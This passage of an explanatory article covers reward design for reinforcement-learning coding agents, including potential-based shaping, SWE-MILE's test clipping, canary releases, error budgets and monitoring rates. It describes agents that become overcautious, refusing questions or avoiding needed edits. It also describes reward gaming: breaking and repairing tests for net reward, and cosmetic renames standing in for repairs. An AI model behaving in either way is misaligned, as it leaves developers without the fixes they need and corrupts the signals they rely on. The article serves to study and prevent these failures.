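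Its current settings would also miss some timid decisions. The program skips steps where the model's next action is nearly certain, so it would not replay habitual timid choices. It also never replays the step that submits the work, which is where an agent with an empty patch decides to stop. Because the alternatives come from the same model, replaying a rename could produce another rename.

Replay can't reveal a fault that appears a month after the merge, because nobody merges the alternative change. A developer could partly solve this by using old tasks and adding the tests people wrote when they later found bugs. Li and colleagues report how many tasks their agent solved, but their results don't show whether replay made it more willing to attempt risky changes.

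### Paying for progress

Rewarding progress within an attempt can help an agent learn a long task, but a badly chosen bonus can make it timid. Course slides from Brown University (2024) describe an agent that should ride a bicycle to a distant goal and gets an extra reward for staying balanced. It may learn to ride in circles if turning towards the goal is risky. Similarly, a coding agent that gets a bonus for every step that leaves all the tests passing could keep making harmless edits.

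Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add such rewards safely. The developer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays for the difference between one state and the next. As *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) writes it, the extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose the potential is the share of tests that pass, and there is no discounting. If a refactoring lowers the share from 1 to 0.6 and then restores it to 1, the agent loses 0.4 and regains 0.4. The temporary breakage has no effect on the total.

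The agent also gains nothing by repeatedly breaking and repairing the code. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that single steps around such a loop may still earn a positive bonus. But the discounted bonuses add up to the same total for every policy that starts from the same state.

The theorem guarantees that the best policy under the original reward is still the best after the developer adds the bonus, so the bonus, like RUDDER's redistribution, can't repair a faulty reward. The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Müller and Kudenko (2025) show that how useful a potential is depends on the agent's initial estimates and the task's own rewards, and that adding a constant to the potential can make it more effective.

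SWE-MILE borrows the idea of potential-based reward shaping but doesn't keep its full guarantee. The classical theorem covers tasks that continue indefinitely with discounting. To preserve the guarantee when an attempt ends, the developer has to give every final state the same potential, because otherwise the total bonus depends on where the agent stops. SWE-MILE instead lets the agent keep credit for partial progress. On a bug report, repairing half the failing tests without breaking others earns a bonus of 0.1, and finding and reading the relevant files earns up to 0.05. An agent that made an honest attempt and failed would score slightly higher than one that did nothing, which should discourage abstention.

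The asymmetric clipping on whole-repository tasks is more worrying. It counts at most three newly passing and six newly failing tests per step. At 0.1 per test, a step that makes 30 tests pass earns 0.3, while ten steps that each make three pass earn 3 in total. The rule therefore favours small steps even when one larger change would make the same tests pass.

Clipping also lets an agent gain reward by repeatedly breaking and repairing tests. Breaking 30 tests in one step loses 0.6, and repairing them three at a time gains 3, for a net gain of 2.4. SWE-MILE credits each step mainly for its own effect, plus a small share of what follows, so the step that broke the tests would still score about −0.25. Its training would probably discourage this loop, but a method that reinforced the total reward would encourage it.

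SWE-MILE solved 63.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 58.2% for GRPO, and also did better on whole-repository tasks. Cui and colleagues measured each component's contribution only on bug reports, where the clipping doesn't apply, so those tests can't show whether the clipping helped. They found that performance fell when the weight on test results became too large, and they suspect that overly strong signals suppress exploration.

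### Making defects less harmful

A team can reduce the harm from defects before it decides how heavily to penalize them. One common method is canarying, which means releasing a change to a small part of the normal workload first. Suppose the shop gives its refactored order module to 5% of customers for a day. If two thirds of the possible faults appear during the trial and do 5% of the usual harm, the refactoring's expected harm falls from 1.5 to 0.55.

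The average defect in the refactoring now does about 3.7 units of harm, so the developer should lower the penalty to match. The refactoring would then earn an average of 0.45 under the flat merge reward, up from −0.5. If the penalty stayed at 10, the agent would still avoid the refactoring even though it had become much safer. The rename would earn more at either penalty, so the reward would still need to include the benefits.

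Some faults can be caught earlier with little delay. SWE-MILE runs tests while the agent works, and these runs took about 7 seconds each but added only about 2 seconds to the average attempt. A developer could also show the agent the results so it could repair a broken test before submitting its work.

Canarying is less useful against slow faults such as memory leaks. Easy reverts can also distort the reward. A team that can undo a change in a minute will probably do so on slight suspicion, so reverts become more common and less serious. A fixed penalty for every revert would then make the agent more timid even though risky changes were doing less harm.

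### A budget for failures

Google's error budgets allow some failures in advance. Product managers set a reliability target for a service over three months, and a monitoring system measures its actual reliability. If the target is to answer 99.999% of requests successfully, the budget is a failure rate of 0.001%. A fault that causes 0.0002% of requests to fail uses a fifth of the budget. Developers may release new versions as long as some of the budget remains.

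Google treats the target as both a minimum and a maximum because a service that greatly exceeds it has probably missed chances to add features or clean up its code. The target also depends on the product. In 2006, Google set a lower one for YouTube than for its business software because YouTube needed to develop quickly. The shop could similarly allow more faults in its help pages than in its payment code.

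Using a budget directly as a reward would work badly. Suppose the shop penalizes only defects beyond the sixth in each quarter. An agent that had caused only two defects would have little reason to test its next refactoring. After the sixth, each further defect would incur the full penalty of 10, so the agent would do better by avoiding refactoring until the next quarter. If the agent couldn't see how much of the budget was left, training would give it a confusing mixture of these two incentives.

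Keeping each penalty proportional to the harm from the defect, and using the budget for decisions about the agent, would be safer. If defects used up the budget too quickly, the team could hold back risky releases or require more tests. If the quarter ended with most of the budget unused and important repairs not made, the developer could check whether the penalty was too high. Google also counts network failures against a service's budget, but a developer should leave these out of the agent's penalty because the agent didn't cause them.

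Economists have a separate argument for tolerating failure. *Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) models a worker who can use a familiar method or try a new one over two periods. Suppose the familiar method succeeds 60% of the time, and one success with the new method would raise its estimated chance of success to 80%. The new method is then worth trying if its initial estimated chance is at least 50%, because the worker can continue with it after a success and switch back after a failure. Ordinary performance pay can discourage the attempt. In the model, the best contract for encouraging it tolerates or even rewards early failure and pays for later success.

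Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, tested pay schemes in a laboratory. Participants ran a simulated lemonade stand for 20 periods and could improve a known strategy or look for a better location. Of those who earned a share of the profits from only the last ten periods, 80% finished in the best location, compared with 60% of those on a fixed wage and 40% of those who earned a share of the profits from all 20 periods. When poor early profits could end the experiment, only 45% of participants paid from the last ten periods' profits found the best location.

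These results carry over to a coding agent only in part. The participants knew the pay rule and could plan around it, whereas a model in training usually has its attempts scored without knowing the rule. Ederer and Manso also found that risk-averse people did worse under ordinary performance pay, and the standard training objective has no risk aversion. In Manso's model, the conflict between employer and worker disappears if neither method requires effort from the worker. The problem of learning which method is better remains, and it does apply to a coding agent. Light penalties early in training could keep the agent attempting refactorings long enough to learn which ones work, provided the attempts took place in copies of the project.

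Holmstrom and Milgrom argue for a fixed wage when important work is hard to measure, but their argument doesn't apply directly to training a model. Dividing both the merge reward and the defect penalty by ten would not change the order of a model's preferences, and GRPO would cancel the change because it usually divides by the standard deviation of the rewards in each group.

A closer equivalent to a fixed wage is a strong penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a standard penalty of weight β, the best policy multiplies each option's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the option's average reward, then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose the agent initially chooses the rename and the refactoring equally often, and their average rewards are 0.9 and −0.5. It learns to choose the rename 80% of the time if β is 1, but 53% of the time if β is 10. The stronger penalty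 keeps the agent close to its original balance of cosmetic and structural work, along with the original model's bad habits.

### Three rates to read together

A developer using any of these designs should track how often the agent edits code, how often it asks questions and how many needed fixes it completes, because any one of these measures can mislead on its own. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the fixed reward of 0.8 made the model's answers more reliable than the separate rewards did, but it also led the model to refuse 44% of the questions. Their combined score for accuracy and reliability was nearly the same with no reward for refusing (0.556) as with a fixed reward of 0.4 (0.561), although the model refused 1% of the questions in the first case and 34% in the second.

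| Editing rate | Question rate | Needed fixes completed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls | Rises | Falls | The agent asks questions to avoid risky edits |
| Falls | Steady | Steady | The agent has dropped needless edits |
| Steady | Steady | Falls | Cosmetic edits have replaced repairs |
| Rises | Falls | Steady | The charge for omission is too high |

The first pattern resembles the one that led Cursor to change Composer's reward. Monitoring the editing rate would not reveal the third pattern, because an agent that renames variables is still editing.

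The developer could also measure the question rate, the last of the three rates, on the fixed mix of jobs used to measure the alignment tax, as long as those jobs were kept out of training. The developer should add some requests so vague that the agent ought to ask a question, because otherwise a low question rate would always look good.

Each design also needs its own check. For value-based rewards, someone should grade a sample of changes without seeing the agent's descriptions. For comparisons within a task, the developer should record how many groups had identical scores, because a rising number could mean the agent has stopped trying different approaches. For progress rewards, the developer should check whether the agent repeatedly breaks and repairs the same tests. For canary releases, the team should track the harm from each defect as well as the number of reverts, and lower the penalty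 when the harm falls.
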